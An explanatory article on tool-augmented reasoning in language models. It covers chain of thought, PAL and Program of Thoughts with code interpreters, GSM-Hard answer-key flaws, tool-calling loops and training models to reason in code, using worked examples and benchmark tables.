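# Tool-Augmented Reasoning in Language Models: PAL, AutoAgents and the Evidence on Reliability

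## How language models reason, where they err, and what a tool changes

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. This procedure includes no calculator or web connection, so the model produces a sum or a date the same way it produces any other text. Tool-augmented reasoning means handing part of a problem to outside software, such as a Python interpreter (which runs Python code), a search engine, a proof checker or sometimes another model. This removes some errors and adds others, so it helps only when the errors removed outweigh those added.

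In *PAL* (program-aided language models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write its solution as a Python program and used an interpreter to compute the answer. Two unrelated projects from 2023 are called AutoAgents. AutoLLM's *AutoAgents* is an open-source agent that answers questions by searching the web. The system in Chen, Dong and colleagues' *AutoAgents* (2023) generates a team of specialised agents for each task.

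### Reasoning in text

Few-shot prompting is an easy way to get a model to do a task. The user puts a few solved examples before the new question, and the model continues the pattern without being changed itself. This works poorly on problems that take several steps if the examples show only questions and final answers, because the model then tends to give an answer without working through the steps.

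*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added worked steps to the example answers in a prompt. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with five and buys two cans of three. The answer shows the steps (two cans make six balls, and five plus six is eleven) as well as the result. Models that saw such examples wrote out their own steps before answering. These intermediate steps in ordinary language are called a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a test of 1,319 grade-school word problems, eight worked examples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%.

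Nobody fully understands why this helps, but Wei and colleagues did rule out some cheap explanations. They used LaMDA 137B, a weaker Google model that chain of thought took from 6.5% to 14.3%. Prompting it to write a row of dots before the answer gave 6.4%, so extra length alone does nothing. Putting the reasoning after the answer gave 6.1%, and asking only for an equation gave 5.4%. The steps had to come first, and they had to be in words. Part of the mechanism is probably simple: every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so an intermediate result on the page is available later. (These are 2022 models. Developers now train models to reason at length without any examples, and scores on GSM8K have risen far beyond these.)

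One mistake in a chain of thought can make the final answer wrong. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model produce 40 different chains per question by drawing each token at random according to its probability instead of always taking the likeliest. They then kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

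This is majority voting, though the most common answer wins even without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that gets a problem right only 30% of the time. If no single wrong answer turns up in more than, say, 10% of chains, the right answer still wins the vote. Voting fails when a model misreads a question the same way in most of its chains, and more samples then make the wrong answer more certain to win. After 40 samples, PaLM's most common answer was still wrong on about a quarter of GSM8K, and the gains flatten at around that number of samples. Voting also needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

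### Formulation errors, execution errors and missing facts

A formulation error is a mistake in setting the problem up. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store. The model's chain of thought subtracts the 6 and arrives at 62 remaining loaves. Its arithmetic is correct, but it should have added the 6, which gives 74.

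An execution error is a mistake in carrying out correct steps. When asked how many thorns there are on 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, LaMDA wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, but the correct product is 600.

Missing facts are a different problem because careful reasoning cannot produce them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues use this to derive a rough lower bound on errors. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

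Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers that LaMDA gave to word problems and sorted them by the repair each one needed. Only 8% were correct apart from the arithmetic. Another 16% had a wrong number in an equation, 22% lacked one step, and 54% needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the question. Formulation errors were therefore far more common than purely arithmetic ones. Arithmetic errors also appeared alongside other mistakes in 34% of the sample, where a calculator alone would not have corrected the answer. When Wei and colleagues attached a calculator to PaLM's chains of thought, its score rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%.

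That result depends heavily on GSM8K, where about half the numbers are integers from 0 to 8, according to a count that Gao and colleagues cite. They made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, then compared the model's written reasoning for 25 questions in both versions. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of them, so the errors came mostly from arithmetic. The mix of errors depends on both the model and the problems, so a tool that is nearly useless on one test can help a lot on another.

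### What happens in a tool call

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It writes a request in a fixed format, and other software carries it out. OpenAI's *Function calling* works through the example of a user who wants to know the weather in Paris.

The developer's application sends the model the user's question and a description of each available tool. Here the only tool is get_weather, which takes a location. The model outputs a tool call, which is structured text that a program can parse, containing the name get_weather and the argument Paris. The application reads the call, runs its own weather function and gets a result of 25°C. It then sends the model a second request containing the tool description, the question, the call and the result. The model uses this text to write its reply, that it is 25°C in Paris.

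A tool's result is added as text to the model's context, the material the model uses to generate the next token. The model does not see the code behind the function. If a tool returns a temperature of 25, nothing in this process checks that the number is right or forces the model to repeat it faithfully. Tool descriptions also take up room in the context, and developers pay for them as input. For some tools, such as web search, the AI company runs the software on its own servers, but the sequence is the same.

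After a tool returns a result, the model can make another call instead of replying, and this repetition makes it an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of steps in advance. A script that always searches once and then always summarises is a workflow. In an agent, the model's output determines which tool runs next, with what input, and when to stop, and each choice can depend on the result of the last call. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The code around the model, called the harness, builds the model's input, executes its calls and enforces limits such as a maximum number of rounds. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define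 an agentic model as the model plus its harness. Two agents with the same model and different harnesses can therefore behave quite differently.

### An error budget

Without a tool, a right answer takes a right formulation followed by a right execution, so roughly

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx f \times e$$

where $f$ is the chance that the model sets the problem up correctly and $e$ is the chance that it then carries the steps out correctly. For a question that turns on a fact, $e$ is the chance of recalling the fact. With a tool,

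$$P(\text{correct}) \approx f' \times c \times u$$

where $f'$ is the chance that the program or query is right, $c$ the chance that the call works (the request parses, the software runs, the return is what it should be), and $u$ the chance that the model uses the return properly.

Both products are approximations, because a wrong chain occasionally reaches the right number and an agent can sometimes repair a failed call on its second try. Still, the budget shows that a tool replaces $e$ with $c \times u$ and may also change $f$.

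Suppose a hypothetical model formulates 90% of problems correctly, and with an interpreter for which $f' = 0.88$, $c = 0.98$ and $u = 0.97$, it gets 84% right. If the problems involve seven-digit numbers and the model executes only 60% of them correctly on its own, its no-tool baseline (the same model on the same problems without tools) is 0.90 × 0.60, or 54%, so the interpreter raises accuracy by 30 points. If the numbers are small and the model executes correctly 98% of the time, the baseline is 88%, and the same interpreter lowers accuracy to 84%.

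In general, the tool helps when $c \times u$ exceeds $e \times f/f'$. If writing a program is as easy as writing the steps in words, the tool helps when using it is more reliable than the model's own execution. As models get better at arithmetic, $e$ approaches 1, and it becomes harder for a calculator to help. For facts the model never learned, $e$ stays close to zero, so even an unreliable search can help. Even with a flawless tool and flawless use of its return, accuracy is only $f'$.

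Measurements fit this account reasonably well. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) compared models with and without tools and found that tools gave the largest average gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and weak or negative gains on mathematics. Search hurt performance on SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, because the extra material makes it harder for the model to recognise when it should not answer.

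The effect can also change sign between models. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), access to tools lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B on mathematics by 4.13 points and raised that of GPT-OSS-20B by 3.96. Qwen wrote 31% fewer reasoning tokens when it had tools, and the paper attributes its lower accuracy to tool calls displacing derivations that the harder problems needed. This explanation, which would mean a fall from $f$ to $f'$, is plausible, but the comparison alone cannot confirm it. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) comes closer to isolating the cause by measuring the loss from the tool-calling format separately from the gain from running the tool. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the loss was more than twice the gain.

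### Points, shares of errors, and reliability

The same improvement can look large or small depending on how one reports it. A gain in percentage points is the difference between two scores. The share of errors removed divides that difference by the errors there were to begin with:

$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

with $a_0$ the accuracy before and $a_1$ the accuracy after. Majority voting gave PaLM 17.9 points on GSM8K, which is 41% of its errors. On MultiArith, an easier set, it gave only 4.6 points (94.7% to 99.3%), but that is 87% of the errors. The calculator's 1.7 points on GSM8K come to about 4%. For the invented interpreter above, the gain on large numbers removes some 64% of the errors, while the 4-point loss on small numbers means over a third more errors than before.

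The share of errors removed is usually the better guide to a tool's effect, because it accounts for how much room there was to improve. It is less reliable when accuracy is already high. MultiArith has 600 problems, so the 87% reduction reflects PaLM going from about 32 mistakes to about 4, and a few errors in the answer key would change it a lot.

Reliability can mean accuracy, which is how often a system is right, or consistency over repeated runs. Suppose two systems both score 80%. One solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 every time, so a user can learn which ones to trust it with. The other has an 80% chance on each task in each run, so it gets any given task right five times in a row only about a third of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on each task as $(2p - 1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed,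 and averages over tasks. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.36. A system that fails every task every time also scores 1, so the measure cannot replace accuracy. The researchers ran 15 models released over 24 months five times on each task and found that outcome consistency was low for all of them, even though accuracy had climbed.

The remaining sense is honest signalling, meaning whether the system's output shows that it has failed or probably has. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence and measured the calibration and discrimination of the ratings. Ratings are well calibrated if tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time, and they discriminate well if successes get higher ratings than failures. A system that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on everything is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide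 which answers to check. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination has not improved on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing and handling files. Kalai and colleagues blame the way most tests are scored. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it doesn't know.

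Tool failures are not always visible to the model. A program that crashes returns an error message, which the model can act on or pass along. A silent failure returns a wrong or empty result with no sign of an error. For example, a program that subtracts the bakery's six returned loaves instead of adding them runs to the end and prints 62.

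## PAL: the model writes a program and an interpreter runs it

In PAL, the model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it, so the model doesn't have to do the calculations itself. Gao and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML 2023, with experiments on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Codex and its scores are long out of date, but the experiments are still useful because Gao and colleagues tested the same model on the same questions with and without the interpreter, then changed one part of the method at a time to see which parts mattered.

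### From worked examples to a program

PAL changes the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt by writing the steps as code and removing the final answer. In the tennis-ball example, the chain of thought works through the sum and ends with the answer, 11. PAL's version stores 5 in the variable tennis_balls and 2 * 3 in bought_balls, then ends with a third line that adds the two. Because the model continues the pattern in the prompt, it also stops after the program and gives no answer.

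The steps can also include ordinary language in comments, which the interpreter ignores. Gao and colleagues found that comments didn't help on arithmetic word problems, so they left them out of those prompts and relied on descriptive variable names, such as money_left. They reused worked examples from earlier chain-of-thought papers where these were available, rewriting them as code, so PAL had no advantage from better-chosen examples.

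For the bakery problem, the program looks roughly like this:

```python
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

The interpreter runs the program once, after the model has finished writing it, and the result is 74. The model never reads this number, because the program's output is the final answer. In the error budget, that makes $u$ equal to 1 and leaves only $f' \times c$. False output from the interpreter also can't mislead the model, as it can in later systems that read the output. The drawback is that the model can't see a crash or an absurd result and try again. Gao and colleagues point out that one could run the program piece by piece and return each result to the model, but they tested only the single run.

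The bakery problem is a slightly odd first illustration for the paper, because the chain of thought went wrong in the formulation, and an interpreter running the same mistake in code would still have given 62. The model set the problem up correctly in Python and incorrectly in English, which could be luck on a single question or could mean that writing code improves the formulation.

In other tasks the division of labour is clearer. One task asks how many vegetables there are in a list that also includes a chair, two tables and three fridges. The model writes a dictionary (a Python table of names and values) containing only the vegetables and their quantities, and the interpreter adds up the quantities. The model still has to recognise that a cauliflower is a vegetable and a fridge isn't. If it leaves out the cauliflower, the total will be one too low.

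### What PAL gained with Codex

Gao and colleagues compared PAL with chain of thought on 13 tasks, and PAL was ahead on all of them. These are eight of the results, with the share of errors removed worked out from their scores:

| Task | Chain of thought | PAL | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6% | 72.0% | 6.4 | 19% |
| GSM-Hard | 23.1% | 61.2% | 38.1 | 50% |
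| SVAMP (short arithmetic problems) | 74.8% | 79.4% | 4.6 | 18% |
| MultiArith | 95.9% | 99.2% | 3.3 | 80% |
| Date Understanding | 64.8% | 76.2% | 11.4 | 32% |
| Colored Objects | 86.3% | 95.1% | 8.8 | 64% |
| Repeat Copy | 68.8% | 90.6% | 21.8 | 70% |
| Object Counting | 73.0% | 96.7% | 23.7 | 88% |

GSM-Hard is the version of GSM8K with numbers of up to seven digits. The scores above come from the paper's main table, but its text gives 20.1% for chain of thought and 61.5% for PAL. With either set of scores, the interpreter removes about half the errors.

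The paper's abstract reports a gain of 15 points on GSM8K, but that compares PAL on Codex with chain of thought on Google's PaLM 540B, which scored 56.9%. Nearly 9 of the 15 points come from switching to Codex, which does better than PaLM on these problems even without an interpreter. The other 6.4 come from writing the reasoning as code and running it in an interpreter. That gain is much larger than the variation across three orderings of the worked examples, where the standard deviation was 1.1 points for chain of thought and 0.16 for PAL.

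These scores also give a rough estimate of $e$, how often Codex carried out its steps correctly. If Codex formulated problems equally well in words and in code, and the programs ran, then $e$ is the chain-of-thought score divided by the PAL score, or about 91% on GSM8K and 38% on GSM-Hard. The ablations below make this assumption doubtful, but the difference between the two estimates is large enough to remain even if the assumption is quite inaccurate.

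PAL removed the largest share of errors on Object Counting, because a chain of thought has to keep a running total through a long list, while `sum` in Python computes it exactly. In Colored Objects, the question describes a row of objects and asks about one of them. Chain of thought became less accurate as the row grew longer, while PAL stayed close to 100%.

The Repeat Copy result deserves less weight. The task asks the model to follow instructions such as writing "duck" four times with a "quack" halfway through. It has only 32 questions, so PAL's 21.8-point gain over reasoning first amounts to seven questions. Codex did better when it answered directly (81.3%) than when it reasoned first, and PAL beat direct answering by three questions.

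On GSM8K, majority voting over 40 samples per question cut PAL's advantage over chain of thought from 6.4 points to 2.4. With voting, chain of thought on Codex reached 78.0% and PAL 80.4%. This makes sense if many of the arithmetic slips are random, because voting removes random errors. Both methods probably need voting to reduce their remaining formulation errors, which the interpreter can't fix. Running an interpreter takes much less compute than generating 39 extra chains of thought.

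### Code without an interpreter, and an interpreter with bad code

PAL has the model write code and an interpreter run it. To separate the effects of these two changes, Gao and colleagues had Codex write the program and then predict its output. This scored 23.2% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% when the interpreter ran the program and 19.7% when Codex answered without writing any steps.

The 49-point gap overstates what the interpreter adds, because this test is harder for the model than ordinary chain of thought. A chain of thought includes each intermediate result, so the model can use the 6 when it writes 5 + 6. A program contains lines like `total = initial + received`, with no values for either variable. Codex therefore had to produce the answer to the whole calculation in one step at the end of the program, which is close to direct prompting and gave close to the same score. The experiment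 does show that writing code doesn't by itself improve on chain of thought, since code without an interpreter scored 42 points lower.

Three other ablations kept the same interpreter but made the code worse. Any drop in performance must come from the program the model writes, since Python computes the same sum regardless of how the program looks.

- Gao and colleagues replaced the descriptive variable names with single letters, so that money_left became e. PAL's score on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% that chain of thought scored in the same comparison. Adding comments that explained each letter brought it back to 69.0%.
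- They compressed each example program into one line, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2`. The score fell to 47.8%.
- They removed both comments and descriptive names on Colored Objects and Date Understanding, and PAL again did worse than chain of thought. Removing only the comments cost little.

The interpreter therefore helps only if the model also reasons while writing the program, and much of that reasoning happens through descriptive variable names. The result fits Wei and colleagues' finding that asking a model for only an equation before the answer barely helps. A multi-step program with descriptive names resembles a chain of thought that an interpreter can run.

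Some evidence suggests that code is a better language to reason in for some tasks. Gao and colleagues looked at 20 Colored Objects questions to see where Codex assigned low probability to the tokens it wrote. In chains of thought, the low-probability tokens were often numbers and positions. The chain would describe the rightmost item as the fifth or the third, depending on how many objects there were. In code it was nearly always `objects[-1]`, which refers to the last item of a Python list of any length, so the model has less to get wrong. This was a manual reading of only 20 cases, so it supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

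The model must also be good enough at programming. Gao and colleagues tried three successive versions of OpenAI's general-purpose text model on GSM8K:

| Model | Chain of thought | PAL | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5% | 8.6% | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9% | 65.8% | +18.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.3% | 69.8% | +4.5 |

The oldest model got two thirds fewer answers right when it had to write code. The next model gained 19 points, and the third gained only 4.5, mostly because its chain of thought had improved so much. These results follow the pattern the error budget predicts. At first $f'$ is too low for the interpreter to help. Then the model learns to program before it learns to calculate reliably. As its calculation improves too, the interpreter has fewer errors left to fix.

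### Why PAL lost 11 points on GSM-Hard

PAL's score fell from 72.0% on GSM8K to 61.2% on GSM-Hard. Chain of thought fell much further, mostly because of arithmetic errors, and putting large numbers into the worked examples raised its score only from 23.3% to 23.8%. Python adds seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so PAL should have lost nothing if the questions in the two sets differ only in one number.

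One possible reason is that a large number changes how the model sets up the problem. This happened in at least one of the 25 questions for which Gao and colleagues compared Codex's reasoning. The question asks for the price of three baskets of green food and three of red, with $2 off each red basket. In the original version, Codex correctly subtracted 3 × 2 = 6 dollars. When the green baskets cost $9,412,763 each, it subtracted 18 × 2 instead. It apparently confused the price of a red basket with the number of red baskets, a mistake that a program could also contain.

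The other possible reason is that GSM-Hard is faulty. Working out 1,319 new answers by hand would have taken too long, so Gao and colleagues mostly used PAL to make the answer key. For the 71% of questions where PAL had solved the original, they put the new number into the same program and ran it. For most of the rest, they sampled more programs until one solved the original, and they worked out the last 50 by hand. They checked 25 of the programs and found them all correct.

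Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported much worse results in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*. They trained a small open model to solve problems with programs, and it scored 70.3% on GSM8K and 54.8% on GSM-Hard. They traced the gap to two causes. First, GSM-Hard's randomly chosen numbers produce absurd answers, such as a fraction of an object or a negative amount. The answer key contains the raw result of the calculation, but the model tended to round the fraction or drop the minus sign. When they scored the model's raw result instead, accuracy rose to 63.3%. Second, the answer key contains errors. Of the first 50 answers still counted as wrong, 25 had an incorrect key because the new number had been put into the question but not into the program that generated the answer.

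Gao and colleagues' paper includes one of the absurd questions. A bumper-car rink has 75 cars in total, of which 9,318,738 are red. It has two fewer green cars than red and three times as many blue cars as green. The rest are yellow, so the calculation gives −46,593,607 yellow cars.

Wrong answers in the key could explain PAL's loss on GSM-Hard, but absurd questions don't, since PAL returns the raw result and so agrees with the key on them. If half of the remaining misses in Chen and colleagues' experiment were errors in the key, then about 18% of GSM-Hard's answers are wrong, more than enough to account for PAL's 11-point loss. This estimate is extrapolated from 50 questions and a different model, so some of the loss may still be real. The same researchers built their own variant of GSM8K by adding around 1,000 to the numbers and using a better method to check the answers. Their model lost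 only 3.7 points on it, and they suspect that errors in the new key account for part of that loss too.

Liao, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *MARIO*, advise against using GSM-Hard until someone fixes it because, they argue, it penalises models for common sense. Their model, also called MARIO, writes explanatory text around its code and reads the output, so it can recognise that something is wrong when a calculation gives a negative number of cups. It scored 50.0% on GSM-Hard, against 56.0% for ToRA-Code, a model of the same size that relies more on code. On MATH, a set of competition problems, MARIO scored 47.0% and ToRA-Code 44.6%.

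PAL's advantage over chain of thought on GSM-Hard is therefore real, but the 38-point gap somewhat overstates it. Both methods were graded against the same faulty answer key, and Codex plainly couldn't multiply large numbers. However, the key favors raw program output, which is what PAL produces, and much of the key was generated by PAL's own programs.

### Program of Thoughts

A nearly identical method appeared shortly after PAL. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) also had Codex write Python with descriptive variable names and used an interpreter to get the answer. They argue that if a problem needs 50 additions in a row and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, the chance that all 50 are right is $0.9^{50}$, or about half a percent. A program can do the additions in a loop of a few lines, which the model has to get right once.

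Program of Thoughts also gives the model access to SymPy, a Python library that solves equations symbolically. This extends the idea from arithmetic to mathematics that few people could do in their heads. In one example, the unknown is an interest rate in a cubic equation. With chain of thought, the model sets up the equation but fails to solve it. With Program of Thoughts, it names the unknown, builds the equation from named parts, and has SymPy solve it.

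When the prompt contained no worked examples, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning in comments rather than in code, so Chen and colleagues lowered the probability of the # character that starts a comment. Some multiple-choice questions need another step after the program runs. If the program calculates that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 AM, for example, the model still has to convert this to a clock time and pick an option. In such cases, Chen and colleagues gave the program's result back to the model, which finished the problem with a chain of thought.

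On GSM8K, Program of Thoughts raised Codex from 63.1% to 71.6%. The gain is 2 points larger than PAL's, but the difference is in the baselines, as Gao and colleagues got 65.6% out of the same model with chain of thought. The final scores of the two methods are very close on most tests:

| Test | PAL | Program of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.0% | 71.6% |
| GSM-Hard | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| SVAMP | 79.4% | 85.2% |
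| ASDiv (elementary-school problems) | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| AddSub | 92.5% | 92.2% |
| MultiArith | 99.2% | 99.5% |

The gaps of about 6 points on SVAMP and ASDiv may come from the prompts. Gao and colleagues note that they reused worked examples from earlier papers, whereas Chen and colleagues chose examples for each benchmark.

The more useful comparison in *Program of Thoughts* is with a calculator. Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the equations in finished chains of thought, which raised Codex's accuracy from 63.1% to 65.4%. Having the model write a program instead added another 6.2 points. They attribute this gap to the calculator's rigid method of extracting equations from text, which missed many of them. Some of the gap may also come from the model formulating problems better in code, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

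They also tested financial questions, where the model has to read a table from a company report and calculate with numbers in the millions. On FinQA, one of these datasets, Codex scored 40.4% with chain of thought and 64.5% with a program, which removes 40% of the errors. Voting over 40 samples hardly narrowed the gap, with scores of 44.4% for chain of thought and 68.1% for programs. On GSM8K, voting had nearly made up for the lack of an interpreter (78.0% against 80.0%). Voting probably helped less on FinQA because a model with little chance of getting a long multiplication right will rarely produce the correct product often enough for it to win the vote.

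GPT-4, a much stronger model, still benefited. With programs it rose from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA.

### What is left for the interpreter on grade-school problems

By early 2025, the best models scored about 95% on GSM8K without tools, and some developers had stopped reporting it. An interpreter can add at most the last few points, and many of those are lost because the question or its listed answer is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 GSM8K questions to several strong models and read every question that at least one of them got wrong. They removed 26 as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise broken, and corrected the answer to one more. In one removed question, a man divides new cows among "the twenty stalls", although there are only ten in the first sentence.

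That is 9% of the sample, which is more than the share of questions the best models get wrong. *KisMATH* (2025) checked 1,000 questions by looking at disagreements with OpenAI's o3 and found only 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers. The two counts differ partly because people have to judge when a clumsy question becomes a broken one. With either count, a difference of a point or two between strong models on GSM8K means very little.

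Vendrow and colleagues cleaned up 15 benchmarks and still found real mistakes by the models. On most of the benchmarks, no model got everything right. But an interpreter doesn't help with most of these mistakes. For instance, when asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85% of the time.

By 2024, running code on GSM8K problems brought some models only a small gain or even a loss. Liao and colleagues list ChatGPT at 80.8% alone and 78.6% with PAL, and GPT-4 at 92.0% alone and 92.9% with a code interpreter. These figures come from other papers with different prompts, and the GPT-4 scores are hard to reconcile with the 97.2% it reached with Program of Thoughts, so they are only a rough guide. Code helped more on the harder problems in MATH, where GPT-4 went from 42.5% to 69.7%.

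*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) provides better controlled evidence on what code still fixes and what it doesn't. It re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a 2025 benchmark that takes 100 questions from GSM8K and makes 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Its creators found that 25 models did worse on the variants and concluded that the models were not really reasoning. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the models, all open and with under 30 billion parameters. They found a statistically significant drop in eight, but in only one after correcting for the number of models tested. They also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals.

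They then gave the eight models new prompts, two of which asked for a Python function that an interpreter would run. Microsoft's phi-2 showed the clearest drop, from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants with the usual chain-of-thought prompt. With the simpler code prompt, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. Across all eight models, larger numbers no longer predicted wrong answers to a statistically significant degree once the interpreter did the arithmetic.

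The models still got many questions wrong. Długosz and colleagues had prepared categories for the crashes they expected, such as syntax errors, undefined variables and division by zero. In one crash, gemma-2b, a small Google model, wrote the digit 0 repeatedly until the number was too large for Python to handle. But most failures were silent, meaning that the program ran without error and returned the wrong number. The interpreter runs the code without access to the question, so it can't detect when a program answers a different one.

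The models are small and mostly from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates don't carry over to current models, though the mix of errors probably does, at least for problems this simple. As models get better at programming, they stop writing code that crashes, and the remaining errors come from code that runs but gives the wrong answer.

A wrong chain of thought is sometimes easier to spot than a wrong program. One problem in the same study involves 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 stacking rings, and the task is to find how many bouncy balls would bring the total to 238. Mistral-7B-Instruct added the toys up to 158 instead of 148, subtracted in the wrong order to get −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error. That answer is obviously wrong. A program with the subtraction reversed would have returned −90 with no warning, and one that left out the rings would have returned 120, which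 looks plausible.

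## Alternating between reasoning and code: accuracy gains and weaker arguments

PAL runs a single program and does not return the output to the model. Later systems do return it, an approach researchers call tool-integrated reasoning. The model reasons in words, writes a program, reads the output and revises, repeating these steps until it gives an answer.

### From a single program to a loop

The procedure fits in a few lines:

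```
context = problem
repeat up to N times:
    text = model(context)        # reasoning, then a program or a final answer
    if text contains a final answer:
        return that answer
    output = interpreter(program in text)    # a result or an error message
    context = context + text + output
return no answer
```

The harness enforces N, usually along with a limit on total text length. PAL is the case where N is 1 and the harness returns the program's output without calling the model again.

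The loop can change every term of the error budget. The chance of a right program, $f'$, can rise because the model doesn't have to get everything right at once. For example, it can print the first few terms of a sequence and look at them before deciding what to calculate. The chance that the call works, $c$, can also rise, since an error message helps the model fix a crash. But $u$, which was exactly 1 in PAL, can now fall, because the model may misread the output or ignore it and go back to doing arithmetic in words. Most of the wrong programs that Długosz and colleagues collected ran without any error, and the loop helps with those only when the wrong number looks wrong.

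ToRA, which Gou and colleagues released in 2023, was one of the first systems to alternate words and code like this, and later systems kept its format. Typically, a stronger model writes solutions in this format, and a smaller model is trained to imitate them.

### Learning when to call code

A model trained only by imitation also copies its teacher's habits about when to run code, which may not suit a student that is worse at algebra or better at arithmetic than the teacher. ReTool, a 2025 training method, therefore adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes what it did in successful attempts more likely.

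Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, follow ReTool's procedure. They first teach the format by imitation, training only on the words and code that the model has to write itself and leaving out the interpreter's output. Then the model works on problems with a real interpreter. Each attempt earns 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, regardless of whether or how often the model ran code. They score each attempt against the others at the same problem:

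$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.87, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If both successes ran a program at a point where the failures multiplied by hand, the model becomes more likely to run a program at similar points, without anyone writing a rule for it. However, a correct answer reached by a lucky guess gets the same reward as one reached by a proof.

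Payoungkhamdee and colleagues also compared models that use an interpreter well with models that use it poorly. The stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned attempts that weren't working and reasoned backward from the target. Strong and weak models split problems into smaller parts equally often. When the training examples included the checking and revising habits, two of three models improved and the third, Qwen3-8B, got worse. So the habits probably explain part of the difference, but a model that shows more of them isn't necessarily better.

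### Putting the reasoning into the code

Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, argue that alternating between words and code causes problems. Models often finish a derivation in words and run code only to confirm it, so the interpreter calculates nothing new. A model that makes an arithmetic error in words may copy the wrong value into its next program as a constant, and the interpreter can't detect the error. Much of the text also only describes, step by step, an algorithm that the program then implements.

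Their alternative is THINC, short for "Thinking in Code". The model writes in words only once, to plan its approach, and then writes one program after another, with any further reasoning in the comments. An ordinary run of the loop is a sequence

$$(q,\; t_1, c_1, o_1,\; t_2, c_2, o_2,\; \dots,\; a)$$

where $q$ is the question, each $t$ is a passage of reasoning, each $c$ a program, each $o$ its output, and $a$ the answer. THINC removes every $t$ after the first.

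To train models in this format, Hwang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, write example solutions. They kept 12,200 that reached the right answer, ran without errors, contained at least three programs and spent less than half their length on planning. They first trained the models to imitate these solutions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers. Partway through reinforcement learning, they dropped the problems that the model being trained already solved on every attempt, because the method learns by comparing rewards across attempts and those rewards were all equal.

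They tested the result on five sets of competition problems, including the American AIME exams of 2024 to 2026. These are the average scores:

| Model | Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | words only | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Python available, no further training | 62.6% |
| ASTER-4B (same base model) | trained to alternate words and code | 73.8% |
| THINC-4B (same base model) | trained to reason in code | 78.1% |
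| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | words only | 75.2% |

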